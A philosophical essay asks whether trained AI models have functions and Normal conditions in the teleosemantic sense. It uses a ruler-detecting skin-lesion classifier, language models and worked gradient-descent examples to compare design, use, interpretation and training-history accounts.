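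The other reply is to look for the purpose in the systems built on the model. Suppose a law firm builds a tool for searching contracts on top of a general model. The firm has planned who will use the tool and on which documents, and we can judge the tool by that plan. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose also concerns AI systems, which can contain a general-purpose model as a component. But this reply supplies conditions for the tool and very few for the underlying model. That might be the right result, since steel has no single intended use either, and we judge a girder by what the builder meant it to support.

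### Intentions that leave no trace

In the skin-lesion case, the engineers' intention seems to have had no effect on what the program learned. Gradient descent responded to the photographs and labels, and would have done the same whatever anyone hoped for. A second team could train a classifier on the same photographs, with the same code and starting weights, and get an identical program, but want it as an example of a program that relies on rulers for a course on the pitfalls of machine learning. On the intention view, the first team has a failed diagnostic tool and the second has an excellent teaching aid. If we want functions to explain what a program does, this looks like a bad result, because the two programs do the same things for the same reasons.

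On Shea's account, an outcome that a system's designers wanted isn't one of its task functions unless the system produces it robustly. The ruler detector probably doesn't recognise malignant lesions robustly, since it does so only where somebody has laid a ruler beside them. Shea can therefore deny that it has the diagnostic function. But then it hasn't failed to perform that function either, and the view was supposed to explain why a misled patient can say that it failed.

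For Millikan, a tool can have a function it is unable to perform, so she can say that the program has its intended function but is defective. The intention also explains why the engineers collected pictures of lesions, labelled them by malignancy and released the program to people with phones, though not why the program responds to rulers. I think this view is a good account of what the program is for but a poor guide to its next output.

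When the EU's legislators amended the Act, they looked beyond intended purpose. From 2 December 2026, it will ban placing on the market systems intended to generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It will also ban systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Including these systems in the ban doesn't imply that their purpose is to make such images. A car's function is to transport people, as Houkes and Vermaas point out, and pollution is something else it does, though its manufacturer can be responsible for both.

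### Can intentions explain intentionality?

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way thoughts and sentences are about things. Millikan and Shea both try to explain it without assuming it, and functions are central to their explanations. Designers' intentions are also about things. If a model's functions come from those intentions, we can't use the functions to explain how the model's states can be about anything without assuming the sort of thing we meant to explain.

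Shea agrees that design functions don't meet his criteria for naturalism, because they depend on the designer's mental states. He includes them in his definition for completeness, since designed systems behave much like the other systems it covers, but they play no part in his account of where meaning originally comes from.

In reply, Millikan explains the intentions too. She thinks intentions get their functions from history, as hearts do, and tools get their functions from intentions. This explanation has one more step than the one for hearts, but it isn't circular. She expects resistance because people tend to believe that what they intend is simply present to their consciousness, and their evolutionary history plainly isn't. She rejects that belief and notes that other philosophers have argued that what someone means can depend on relations between the person and the world. If they are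 right, she asks, why shouldn't some of those relations be historical?

Her answer depends on the success of her wider theory of the mind, which is a lot to assume just to settle what a classifier is for. We can instead take it for granted that people have intentions, as we do when we talk about can openers, and ask only what would count as success for the model. Any meaning the model's states get this way comes from people's intentions, not from the model itself. Shea allows that a computer database may represent whatever its programmer intends it to represent, but nobody would conclude that the database has thoughts about its entries. This account is probably enough for a patient whose phone wrongly shows "benign", since it explains why that result is an error, but someone who wants to know whether a language model understands anything will need more.

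## The view that later use, present organisation or interpretation supplies the conditions

If training or design gives a model its purpose, the model has that purpose before anybody uses it. But people put things to uses their makers never thought of, and a new use can replace the old one. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and now it is a toy.

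Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, use this example to argue that a language model's function can change too. They think this matters because the standards to which we hold a model depend on what it does. They don't think using something as a toy is enough to make it one. Play-Doh changed function because the manufacturer also refined it for play. WD-40's makers, by contrast, developed it to displace water from machine parts, but many people use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so they say it is still only a water displacer.

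They think language models are like Play-Doh, because engineers optimise them after pre-training for answering questions or giving advice. By this test, a chatbot that thousands of people use for company, but that nobody has retrained for that purpose, is like WD-40. Use changes a model's function only by leading to more training. The Normal conditions would still come from training history, although that history would be longer and users would have influenced it.

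### Recent selection

Philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 theory suggests a different conclusion about WD-40. The company presumably keeps making it partly because people buy it to fix squeaky hinges. If so, new cans exist partly because earlier cans stopped hinges squeaking, whether or not anyone has changed the formula.

Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory is a selected-effects theory with a time limit. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) quotes the full definition. Roughly, an item has the function F if it belongs to a family of items that share copied properties, and one reason such items exist now is that selection favoured earlier members "in the recent past" for doing F. Millikan sets no time limit, but Godfrey-Smith adds one because the effect that selection first favoured may not be what a trait is for now. For example, feathers may have spread because they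 kept animals warm, and bones may have begun as a store of phosphates. The limit also explains how a trait can lose its function, as the eyes of naked mole rats have.

Capraru points out in *Teleological functional explanations* that the definition covers only parts of "biologically real systems", so it doesn't apply to artefacts. We can drop that restriction to apply the definition to models. Suppose medical archivists discover that the skin-lesion classifier is very good at finding photographs with a ruler in them, which they need for measuring how lesions grow. The company stops making it for phones and produces new copies only because archivists keep buying them. After a while, the classifier's function would be to find rulers. Its Normal conditions would be whatever conditions explain its recent success in the archives, such as rulers that look like the clinic's, and a missed malignancy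 would no longer count against it.

Schwartz objects that a useful trait can persist without recent selection. Capraru retells an example from Philip Kitcher about moths whose wing pattern camouflages them. A few moths appear with an even better pattern, but they die when somebody happens to spray insecticide where they live. The old pattern survives by accident, but its function is surely still camouflage. Models can stay in use for equally irrelevant reasons. A hospital may keep an old model because replacing it would take months of paperwork, or because the supplier of a better one went bankrupt. If nobody tried an alternative, the model was not selected over anything. The same is true of WD-40 if the company never sold a version that worked less well on hinges.

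Godfrey-Smith accepts that if traits persist mostly through inertia, many claims about functions are false. Schwartz objects that biologists seldom know whether selection has recently maintained a trait for a particular effect, so on this view they could hardly ever be confident that hearts are for pumping blood. Schwartz proposes instead that for a trait to have the function of doing F, selection must have favoured it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and doing F must recently have contributed importantly to survival and reproduction. If we adapt this to models, the hospital's old model could keep its function just by remaining useful, provided that training, or something else in its past, counts as selection.

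It is also hard to say what counts as recent. Paul Griffiths, who defends a similar theory, sets the period by how long we would expect mutations to take to wear away a useless trait. The weights of a released model don't mutate, so by this measure the model could go unused for a century and still have its function.

New models are a bigger problem for this view. A classifier released this morning has no record of use. If its first user gets a wrong answer, past success with users can't provide the standard that makes the answer a failure, unless the classifier is a copy of one people have already used.

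### Words with a history of their own

A new language model still produces words that people have long used. Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a model can use those words meaningfully even if it has no mental states.

The argument relies on Millikan's account of language, in which words and grammatical forms have lineages, as hearts do. People keep reproducing a form because of what it does for speakers and hearers. For example, the function of the declarative form, which we use to state things, is to give hearers true beliefs. It does this when the sentence matches a state of affairs, much as a bee dance works when it matches the position of nectar. A sentence has this function because of its lineage, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind.

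We then need to know whether a model's words belong to the same lineage. If an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, its marks don't belong, since the function of the words played no part in the ant's movements. Grindrod also excludes a bi-gram model, a program that adds whichever word is most likely to follow the last one. A large language model is supposed to be different because in pre-training it picks up the factors that led people to use a word, and those factors help explain why it later produces the word.

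On this view, the Normal conditions for a model's sentences would be those of human speech. When a model writes "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they include Warsaw being the capital of Poland and the reader understanding English. Neither condition depends on raters or designers. The view is attractive because it explains why "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is wrong even when the model that wrote it has only learned to predict text.

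Grindrod also imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would presumably predict new text very well, so Grindrod concludes that learning to predict doesn't by itself connect a model to the world. If Grindrod is right about lineages, an ordinary model's words are connected to the world through the history of the words it learned from, and the artificial language has no such history.

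The bi-gram model is hard to exclude, though. It writes "Francisco" after "San" because people have often written about San Francisco, and they did so because the name served to pick out the city. The name's function is therefore part of the explanation here too. Millikan's first condition requires only that an item reproduces earlier ones and exists because of what they did, not that the copier has analysed anything. Grindrod grants that a word's function explains a model's use of it in a different way from a person's, but that isn't enough to distinguish the two programs.

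A more serious limitation is that these functions belong to words and sentences, not to the model that produces them. A photocopier produces meaningful sentences, but it hasn't failed when it copies a false one. When Williams's model continues the text of someone bad at geography, the model may succeed at its task even if its sentence fails as a statement. Grindrod's argument also doesn't apply to a program such as DQN, whose outputs are moves in a game.

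### Contributions to present goals

Some philosophers leave history out of functions. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define a trait's function as its regular contribution to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. If a mutation allows a bacterium to digest a new sugar, digesting it is already a function before selection has had time to favour it. The contribution has to be regular to rule out flukes. Escaping bombs isn't a function of headaches, even if someone with a headache goes out to a pharmacy and so escapes a bomb at the office.

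A trained model doesn't seem to have any of these four goals. Dong and Piccinini describe them as goals that organisms spend energy on and that populations must pursue to survive, but a file of weights will last on a disk without doing anything. Dong and Piccinini also discuss a related account in which a part's function is to help maintain a system that in turn maintains the part, as a heart does for a body. A model could be in such a loop if it earned the money that paid for its electricity, but then the system it helped to maintain would be a company. A target-seeking missile has something like a goal in a weaker sense, since it corrects its course when deflected. Capraru thinks that sophisticated artefacts can have such end states, but denies that these amount to purposes by themselves.

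Models do, however, have users with goals. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, hold that an artefact's function is its regular contribution to its users' goals, even if somebody made the artefact by accident. Coelho Mollo and Millière's accidental double of a language model would therefore have the same functions as the original if people used it in the same way. The Normal conditions would be what Dong and Piccinini call "appropriate conditions", and we would learn about the function by looking at cases where the model helps its users.

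Critics of Dong and Piccinini imagined a pneumonia pandemic so severe that most lungs stop oxygenating the blood, and asked whether lungs would then lose their function. Dong and Piccinini reply that lungs would keep it, because a pandemic isn't an appropriate condition and because if lungs did contribute to survival, they would do so by oxygenating blood. Like Millikan, Dong and Piccinini allow for the rarity of successful sperm by counting only the cases where a sperm does contribute to survival or fitness.

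This reasoning is hard to apply to the skin-lesion classifier, which answers "benign" every time on phones. Users want to know whether to see a doctor, and an answer that never varies can't help them decide, so there are no helpful cases to look at. We might say instead that the classifier would help if it recognised malignant lesions, and that recognising them is therefore its function. Fabian Hundertmark, one of the critics, objects in a comment on the post that this assigns functions too freely. It would also make releasing eggs a function of the womb, because a womb that released eggs would help its owner to reproduce.

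We could avoid this by requiring that some wombs, or some copies of the classifier, have done the job. Hundertmark thinks the pandemic then becomes a problem again. The requirement would also mean that a classifier that has never worked has no function it could fail to perform.

It is also unclear what makes a condition appropriate. Dong and Piccinini exclude pandemics with an "of course" and tell us to observe items that are functioning well. This looks like the circular definition that Millikan rejected in the case of the mouse Amos.

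### Choosing a task

Researchers can test whether a model represents something before philosophers agree on what the model is for. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who has proposed ways to test for representations in language models, stipulates the task. For example, a researcher could stipulate that the task is to choose verbs that agree with their subjects. The researcher could then alter the activity that seems to encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and see whether the model chooses worse. The researcher would also stipulate the Normal conditions by deciding which sentences to include.

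Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, explains how an interpretation can supply a standard of correctness without appealing to history. In her example of a machine that adds, the theorist specifies a mathematical function (addition) and a mapping from the machine's physical states to numbers. After the machine enters the states that stand for 57 and 43, it should enter the state that stands for 100. If it enters the state for 99, it has made a mistake. If damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned without giving a wrong answer.

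We can interpret the skin-lesion classifier's answers in at least two ways. If we map them to "malignant" and "benign", the classifier is wrong about every malignant lesion on the phones. If we map them to "ruler" and "no ruler", it makes no mistakes on the phones or at the clinic. The second interpretation lets us better predict what the program will do next, and Egan values interpretations partly because they let us predict what a device will do in new circumstances. But if we always choose the interpretation that best fits a program's behaviour, few programs will ever make mistakes.

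If we choose in some other way, the standard seems to belong to the researcher and not to the model. Williams, for instance, thought Chen and colleagues were wrong to score pre-trained models on geography. If stipulating a task were enough, they could have replied that they had stipulated geography. Their experiment could still support the conditional conclusion that if the model's job is to get geography right, it uses this activity to do it. But nobody could infer from it that the model has that job.

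### Doing without purposes

Egan also doubts that cognitive science needs purposes at all. The philosopher Karen Neander had argued that it relies on the same functions as biology, which depend on selection. Egan replies that singling out one of a thing's effects as its purpose does presuppose selection or design, but she denies that scientists who explain thinking as computation have to do this.

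One of Neander's main examples is the toad, which turns towards worm-like things that move lengthwise. Scientists have traced this behaviour to T5-2 cells in the toad's midbrain and worked out what makes them fire. Egan argues that this work essentially explained how the toad recognises prey. Only afterwards could anyone say what selection had favoured the cells for, so the function can't have been part of the explanation. The same could be true of the classifier. Once engineers know that it responds to rulers, they can predict that it will miss every malignancy on the phones without settling what it is for.

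An older theory defines functions without appealing to purpose. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, complained that philosophers almost always assumed that we ascribe a function to something in order to explain why it is there. He proposed that functions explain how a system is able to do what it does. If some units in the classifier respond to the marks along a ruler's edge, their function in this sense is to help it answer "malignant". On this theory, there are conditions in which a part has a certain effect, but none of them are Normal conditions.

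Dong and Piccinini object that Cummins's account gives us too many functions, because neurons give off heat as well as transmitting signals, and both are causal roles. A defender of Cummins can reply that researchers choose which capacity to explain, and that heat matters only to some capacities. But then what counts as a function depends on a researcher's interests, as it does with a stipulated task.

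But Egan can't leave out the surroundings entirely. On one theory of vision she discusses, the visual system calculates how sharply brightness changes across an image. She points out that this would help an animal see only in some environments, such as ours, where sharp changes often correspond to the edges of things. On another theory, the visual system works out the shape of a moving object from three views of four points on it, which succeeds only because most objects are rigid. Facts like these play much the same role as Millikan's Normal conditions, but they explain how a mechanism succeeds in the animal's "normal environment", whatever happened to its ancestors.

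Egan doesn't define a normal environment, and it is hard to say which one is normal for the classifier. Detecting rulers is a good way to find malignant lesions at the clinic, but not on phones. Calling the clinic normal because the classifier learned there returns us to training history, and calling phones normal because the engineers meant it for them returns us to design. A thorough sceptic would drop the word "normal" and report only that the method works in one place and not in the other, which may be all an engineer needs. On that view, a patient with a missed malignancy could still say that the word on her screen was false, but not that the program had failed to do what it was for.

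## Whether training is the kind of process that gives functions

If training history gives a model its functions, training has to resemble natural selection in whatever respect lets selection give a heart its function. Goldstein and Levinstein think it does, and call training a form of artificial selection in which weights that reduce error are more likely to be retained, as traits that help an animal survive are more likely to persist. But gradient descent works by changing weights, and it isn't obvious that it retains anything.

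### One step of training

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and outputs *wx* for an input *x*. The weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is also 2. The model outputs 1, and the loss is the square of the error, (1 − 2)² = 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is 2(*wx* − 2)*x* = −4, so a slightly higher weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The model now outputs 1.8, and its loss is 0.04.

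We could also improve the model by selection. We make three copies with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and try them on the same example. Their losses are 1.96, 1 and 0.36, so we keep the copy with 0.7 and delete the others.

Gradient descent did better here, and the two weights also have different histories. The surviving model has a weight of 0.7 because it performed better with that weight than its rivals did with theirs. Gradient descent arrived at 0.9 by calculating, from the performance of 0.5, that a higher weight would lower the loss. Selected-effects theories explain why a thing is there by what earlier things of its kind did, but no model had used 0.9 before gradient descent installed it.

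Selected-effects theorists give a new mutation no function until its effects have helped to preserve or spread it, and nobody concludes from this that hearts have no function. So it may not matter that 0.9 was new, provided that it later persists because of what it does. But if we repeat the step on the same example, the weight becomes 0.98, and then 0.996. Success in evolution leads to more copies, whereas success here only makes the next correction smaller, and gradient descent still replaces 0.9 after a single use.

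A weight of exactly 1 would get no correction and would persist because its outputs were right. Butlin's claim that training preserves weights with the right effects is therefore true of the end of successful training, but less accurate about how the weights reached their values.

### Copying

Millikan's first condition requires an item to be a reproduction of earlier ones. In her 1984 book, this means that if the original had been different in the relevant respect, the reproduction would have been different in the same way, so resemblance alone is not enough. A photocopy is a reproduction in this sense because if the original had contained a different word, the copy would have contained that word too.

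Evolutionary search, in which a program makes many copies of a model, alters them at random, tests them and makes further copies of the best, passes this test too. If one of the weights in the best copy had been 0.6 instead of 0.7, the copies made from it would have started with 0.6.

This gradient step doesn't copy the old weight. If the old weight had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, the new one would have been 0.92 instead of 0.9, so most of the difference would have disappeared. But engineers usually take much smaller steps. With a step size of 0.001, 0.5 becomes 0.504 and 0.6 becomes about 0.603, so each new weight is very nearly a copy of the last.

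This helps less than it might seem to, because Millikan's condition requires a single property to be both copied and there because of what it did. The 0.5 in the new weight of 0.504 is copied from the old weight, but it performed badly and was kept only because the step was small. The extra 0.004 is there because it lowers the loss, but it isn't copied from anything.

Dispositions are better candidates than individual weights. Suppose the skin-lesion classifier starts out ignoring rulers. The first photograph of a malignant lesion with a ruler beside it leaves the classifier slightly more inclined to answer "malignant" when a ruler is present. That inclination then affects its answers to later photographs, usually for the better. If it had usually made them worse, gradient descent would have removed it. By the end of training, the classifier has a strong disposition that descends from the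 weak one, which survived because it usually improved the classifier's answers.

That is close to what Millikan requires, but past success explains why training didn't remove the disposition, not why training made it stronger. Gradient descent strengthens the disposition because a stronger one would lower the loss further, and it does so by smaller amounts as the answers improve.

### Retention without copies

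The philosopher Justin Garson has generalised the selected-effects theory so that copying isn't necessary. On his version, a trait's function is an activity that led to its differential reproduction, or just its differential retention, within a population. He was thinking partly of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain keeps some and loses others, depending partly on their activity, and a synapse can survive without being copied.

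Without the reference to a population, this theory would wrongly imply that a rock's hardness has a function, since hard rocks outlast soft ones on a beach. Garson avoids this by requiring that the members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Synapses can meet this requirement by competing with one another, but rocks don't meet it because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's.

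The successive values of a single weight don't form a population in this sense, because they never exist together. The different weights in a network do exist together, and they affect one another. Once the classifier can predict most of the labels from rulers, its errors are small, so training makes little change to the weights that respond to the lesion's colour. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then stays large only if training on the examples keeps enlarging it. This looks much like competition to be retained, so Garson's theory can probably cover some trained networks, although it fits features such as sensitivity to rulers better than individual weights.

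Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, drops the population as well. His aim is to explain adaptation, not to define functions, and he says that cumulative selection occurs in any system that meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. Each state tends to last about as long as the states shortly before it.

His main example is a lock with 23 lettered wheels. If we spin all the wheels once a second and hope for the right phrase, we should expect to wait about 10<sup>25</sup> years. If we instead leave each wheel alone once it shows the right letter, we should expect to finish in about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and nothing reproduces.

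Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, and the one-weight model shows why they might belong there. Its weight moved by 0.4, then 0.08, then 0.016, so better values lasted longer in the sense that the weight moved away from them more slowly. The requirement of random variation is harder to meet. Engineers often choose training examples at random, but the computer calculated the move to 0.9.

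When a model is trained with a gradient, later success can still explain why a disposition persists, but it explains less about where the disposition came from. A letter lock that responded to each wrong letter by showing how far to turn the wheel would open sooner than one that didn't, and the right letters would stay in place for the same reason in both. But to explain how the letters got there, we would have to mention the display, which already contained the answer. In supervised learning, the labels similarly contain the right answers before the model produces them.

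### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program can be rewarded only for actions it has tried. If it has never opened the door to the room with the gem, no reward can favour opening that door.

Training is also mathematically connected to selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a proof that, as its steps become very small, one model of reinforcement learning approaches the replicator dynamics, which are equations for how competing types spread through a population. In their standard form, a type's share *p* grows at the rate *p*(*r* − *r̄*), where *r* is the type's payoff and *r̄* is the average payoff. Suppose a program is equally likely to make either of two moves, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The probability of the better move starts to rise at the rate 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the probability of the other falls at the same rate. Because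 the probabilities must add up to 1, one move can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely, much as Garson requires.

The program may still store these tendencies in weights that gradient descent adjusts, so the weights can be new even when the program has made the move before. But the tendency to make the move has a history of success. For language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback is therefore closer to selection than pre-training is, because it rewards answers that the model itself produced.

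### Equations for both processes

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) finds the same mathematical structure in gradient descent and natural selection. In both, each step is a force, such as a gradient, multiplied by something that rescales it. For example, Grimmer (2026) shows in *Direct From Darwin* that the average genotype of an asexual population changes each generation by *V* × *f*, where *V* is the population's variance and *f* measures how steeply fitness rises with the genotype. If the variance is small, *f* is close to a gradient and *V* acts as the step size.

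We can check this with the three copies from earlier. Suppose that each copy leaves offspring in proportion to *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is its loss, instead of only the best copy being kept. The average weight then rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. The variance of the three weights is about 0.027, and a gradient step from 0.5 with that variance as the learning rate gives about 0.61.

Grimmer proves that several gradient methods become faithful simulations of evolution if engineers add a particular kind of noise, which corresponds to genetic drift. This is a strong mathematical result, but functions depend on what actually happened. In these simulations, a model's weights represent the average of a population. The other members, whose deaths would cause selection, exist only in the calculation. Similarly, one equation can describe the growth of both a debt and a bacterial colony, even though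 debts don't reproduce.

Grimmer also discusses work by Whitelam and colleagues in which a program proposes random changes to the weights. It accepts every change that lowers the loss, and accepts changes that raise the loss with a probability that falls as the increase gets larger. On average, this approximates gradient descent with some noise. Two models could therefore end up with much the same weights, one by trying changes and the other by calculating them. If functions require weights that have been tried, only the first model would have functions.

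### Where the selection happens

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, think that selection acts on the population of algorithms that researchers publish. The algorithms vary from paper to paper, new papers inherit features from old ones, and some features spread while others disappear. They compare training itself to development, the process by which a body grows, rather than to selection. Genes don't specify the position of every blood vessel, because vessels grow in response to cells that need oxygen. Similarly, gradient descent fits the weights to the data without a programmer specifying them.

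Kaznatcheev and Kording want to explain why deep learning works so well, and don't discuss what a model's weights are for. But if their comparison is right, we shouldn't expect the selection that explains a model's functions to happen during its training run. The weights could still have functions. A particular blood vessel is for carrying blood even if no ancestor had one in quite that place, and Millikan's derived functions may allow something similar for weights. The comparison also doesn't rule out selection within development, which happens in the brain if Garson is right about synapses.

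*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) describes evolution at two levels. In an outer loop, engineers try different settings, such as the step size for gradient descent. In an inner loop, gradient descent searches for good weights under each setting. The outer loop is the clearer case. If engineers train ten models and release copies of the best, each copy exists because the original performed well, which is close to Millikan's first condition.

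A single round of choosing among models is not cumulative selection, though. Arthur doesn't count a stack of ever finer sieves as cumulative selection, because the sieves only filter beads that are already there. Choosing among ten models could explain why we have the one that detects rulers, but not how it came to detect them.

### The gas leak

A defender of the training-history view might drop the requirement of selection and say that a feature has a function whenever it persists because of its effects. Larry Wright proposed roughly this theory in 1973. Christopher Boorse's counterexample is a gas leak that persists because it poisons the people who try to repair it. The theory would give functions to trained weights, but it would also give one to the leak.

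Shea excludes the leak by accepting only certain processes, such as learning, as sources of functions. A list of processes looks arbitrary by itself, but Butlin adds two reasons to Shea's for including learning. Learning can build complex adaptations cumulatively, and every real form of learning has functions of its own, which come from natural selection or from a designer.

Butlin also says that in all processes of this kind, an environment supplies inputs to an entity whose features can persist or change. The entity's outputs affect the environment, and feedback then determines which features persist. This description alone may not exclude the leak, because the hose puts out gas, and whether the repairer collapses determines whether the hole stays open.

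Even requiring differential retention doesn't clearly exclude a leak that persists by disabling its repairers. Suppose a pipe has many leaks, and repairers mend the small ones but collapse at the large ones. The large leaks last longer because they disable the repairers. If there are only a few repairers, a leak that disables one also protects the other leaks, so the leaks affect one another's chances of persisting, as Garson requires of a population.

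Unlike the leaks, gradient descent produces cumulative improvement. No leak gets better at poisoning people because of how earlier leaks did, whereas in training the rise from 0.9 to 0.98 builds on the earlier rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Over thousands of steps, a network can acquire abilities that random guessing would almost never find. This cumulative improvement seems a better reason to say that training gives functions than any claim that training copies successful weights.

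### One loss, many abilities

Even if training gives a model functions, the model may also be able to do things that are not among them. Elber-Dorozko gives a related warning about brains in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. Neuroscientists often train a network on a task that people can perform, find that its activity correlates with brain activity, and suggest that the two work alike because both were optimised for the task. In one such study, a network trained to classify objects predicted about 48.5% of the variance in the activity of individual neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains.

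Elber-Dorozko objects that many abilities don't come from an optimising process of their own. A lightbulb gives off heat, but someone who modelled it as a radiator would miss that its parts are arranged to produce light. Similarly, people can play chess, but their brains didn't evolve to play it. Other abilities are part of a broader ability. Telling zebras from tigers presumably helped our ancestors, but evolution didn't optimise it separately from the rest of vision. A network trained only on those two animals might call anything black and white a zebra, which wouldn't work for someone who also had to recognise pedestrian crossings.

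She is criticising models of the brain, but the same caution applies to the functions of trained models. AlexNet learned 1,000 categories under a single loss. If telling zebras from tigers helped to reduce that loss, it can be one of the functions of the network's weights, even though no separate process optimised it. An ability that made no difference to the loss is more like the heat from the bulb. For example, if clinic staff used rulers more often on legs than on arms, activity inside the skin-lesion classifier would be some evidence of which limb was in the photograph, but that wouldn't make identifying limbs one of the classifier's functions.

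Activity that correlates with a task is weak evidence of a function. Elber-Dorozko cites an experiment in which Jonas and Kording used standard neuroscience methods to study a microprocessor running three video games. They identified a "Donkey Kong transistor", although nobody had designed a transistor for that game.

The breadth of the training task also affects the Normal conditions. If a network learned to recognise only zebras and tigers and succeeded by colour, its success depended on nothing else in the pictures being black and white. A network that also had to learn to recognise pedestrian crossings and chessboards couldn't have relied on that condition, so its success with zebras would need a different explanation.

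## Whether the conditions are the whole training distribution or only what explains past success

The training-history view began with the claim that a model's Normal conditions are whatever explains the successes that shaped the model. Engineers often explain a model's failure by saying that the input was outside the training distribution, which suggests a simpler version of the view, on which the Normal conditions are the training distribution itself.

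The two claims have different implications for the skin-lesion classifier. Of its 10,000 training photographs, 100 show a benign lesion with a ruler and 100 show a malignant lesion without one. The classifier detects rulers, so it gets all 200 wrong. These photographs are part of the training distribution, but they can't help explain the classifier's successes because it had none on them. If Normal conditions are the ones that explain success, one of them was missing in 2% of the training cases.

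A distribution also can't be a Normal condition, because a Normal condition either holds or fails on a particular occasion. When a beaver slaps its tail, for example, danger is either present or absent. A distribution describes a whole collection, and a single photograph can only be common or rare in it.

### What the loss counts

The best argument for the first claim starts from what training tries to reduce. The expected loss of a model with weights θ is

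*L*(θ) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*),

where the sum covers every pair of an input *x* and a label *y*, *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of that pair in training, and ℓ is the model's loss on it. In practice, engineers average the loss over the examples they have. Every case counts in proportion to its probability. If success is a low expected loss, then the whole distribution seems to set the standard, and it would be arbitrary to leave any of it out.

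But a case can count towards the loss and do little to change the weights. Suppose the classifier calculates a number *z* and turns it into a probability of malignancy, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). The loss is −ln *p* for a malignant lesion and −ln(1 − *p*) for a benign one, so its derivative with respect to *z* is *p* − 1 or *p* respectively. The derivative is −0.5 for a malignant lesion given a probability of 0.5 and −0.01 for one given 0.99, so the first pushes *z* upwards fifty times as hard. The effect on a particular weight also depends on how much that weight affects *z*. If one malignant lesion in a hundred is at 0.5 and the rest are at 0.99, that one contributes about a third of the derivative summed over all hundred.

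The Normal conditions also can't be those of the examples that pushed hardest, because the size of a push measures error. Suppose the classifier responds only to rulers and starts by giving every photograph a probability of 0.5. Among the photographs with rulers, the 1,900 malignant ones push the output up with a total of 950, and the 100 benign ones push it down with a total of 50. The output for rulers rises until it reaches 0.95, the share of these photographs that are malignant. Each malignant example then pushes with 0.05 and each benign one with 0.95, so the total is 95 in each direction.

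By the end of training, the photographs on which rulers mislead the classifier influence its weights as strongly as those on which rulers help it. The misleading photographs partly explain why its output is 0.95 rather than 0.99, but not why it is right when it is right, which is what a Normal explanation has to explain.

### Four differences

Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* quotes Millikan's strict 1984 definition of the most proximate Normal explanation. Such an explanation starts with the structure of the items and adds conditions they were in when they performed the function, along with the laws of nature. The performance must follow from these without gaps. The conditions must be uniform across as many past cases as possible, and the explanation must be the least detailed one that works. These requirements exclude much of what the training distribution includes.

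A model learns nothing from some frequent inputs. If the clinic's collection also contained 3,000 black frames, taken with the lens cap on, and the staff had filed half under each label, the classifier would give them all 0.5. The effects of the two halves on its weights would then cancel out. Black frames would make up almost a quarter of the training distribution, but there would be no success with them to explain beyond lucky guesses.

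Wrong labels are a harder case. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) says they are common when people collect data from the web and label it using rough rules or non-experts. If a benign lesion is labelled "malignant" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.01, the example pushes the classifier towards the label with a force of 0.99, close to the maximum. A large network might memorise that photograph, which would count as a success as measured by the loss. But the explanation, that this photograph came with this label, covers only one case, like the wind that carries bees to nectar. However, the requirement of uniformity doesn't help if the staff mislabelled every lesion of a certain kind. Matching those labels would then be a regular success, and we would need a standard from somewhere else, such as the engineers' intentions, to call it a mistake.

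Thirty photographs of malignant streaks under fingernails would be only 0.3% of the clinic's 10,000, but a classifier might have learned to recognise such streaks from those thirty alone. The Normal conditions for that ability would be whatever those photographs had in common that allowed the classifier to succeed. Its other abilities may have different Normal conditions, so a single model can have many sets of Normal conditions even though it has one training distribution.

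Finally, some facts are the same throughout training. Perhaps every ruler was white with black marks, and every photograph came from a camera bought in March. Both facts have a probability of 1 in the training distribution, so their frequencies give us no reason to treat them differently. An explanation of the classifier's success would include the rulers' appearance but not the month the camera was bought. It might also include the fact that staff laid rulers beside lesions that worried them, even though no photograph records this habit.

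### Oxygen, infected flies and crows

Philosophers have argued about constant and very specific conditions in the case of the frog. A frog that caught a fly also needed oxygen and gravity, so if its signal is about the conditions that explain its past success, it might seem to be about oxygen as well as food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shea's (2005) reply that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, meaning that when the signal is absent, success doesn't require them and they don't Normally hold. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, similarly argues that background conditions are the same for every signal in a system, so they can't distinguish one signal's content from another's.

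Oxygen, like the weather in the bee example, is still a Normal condition even if the signal isn't about it. A working camera is also a Normal condition for the classifier. So a fact that never varied in training can be a Normal condition, provided that success depended on it.

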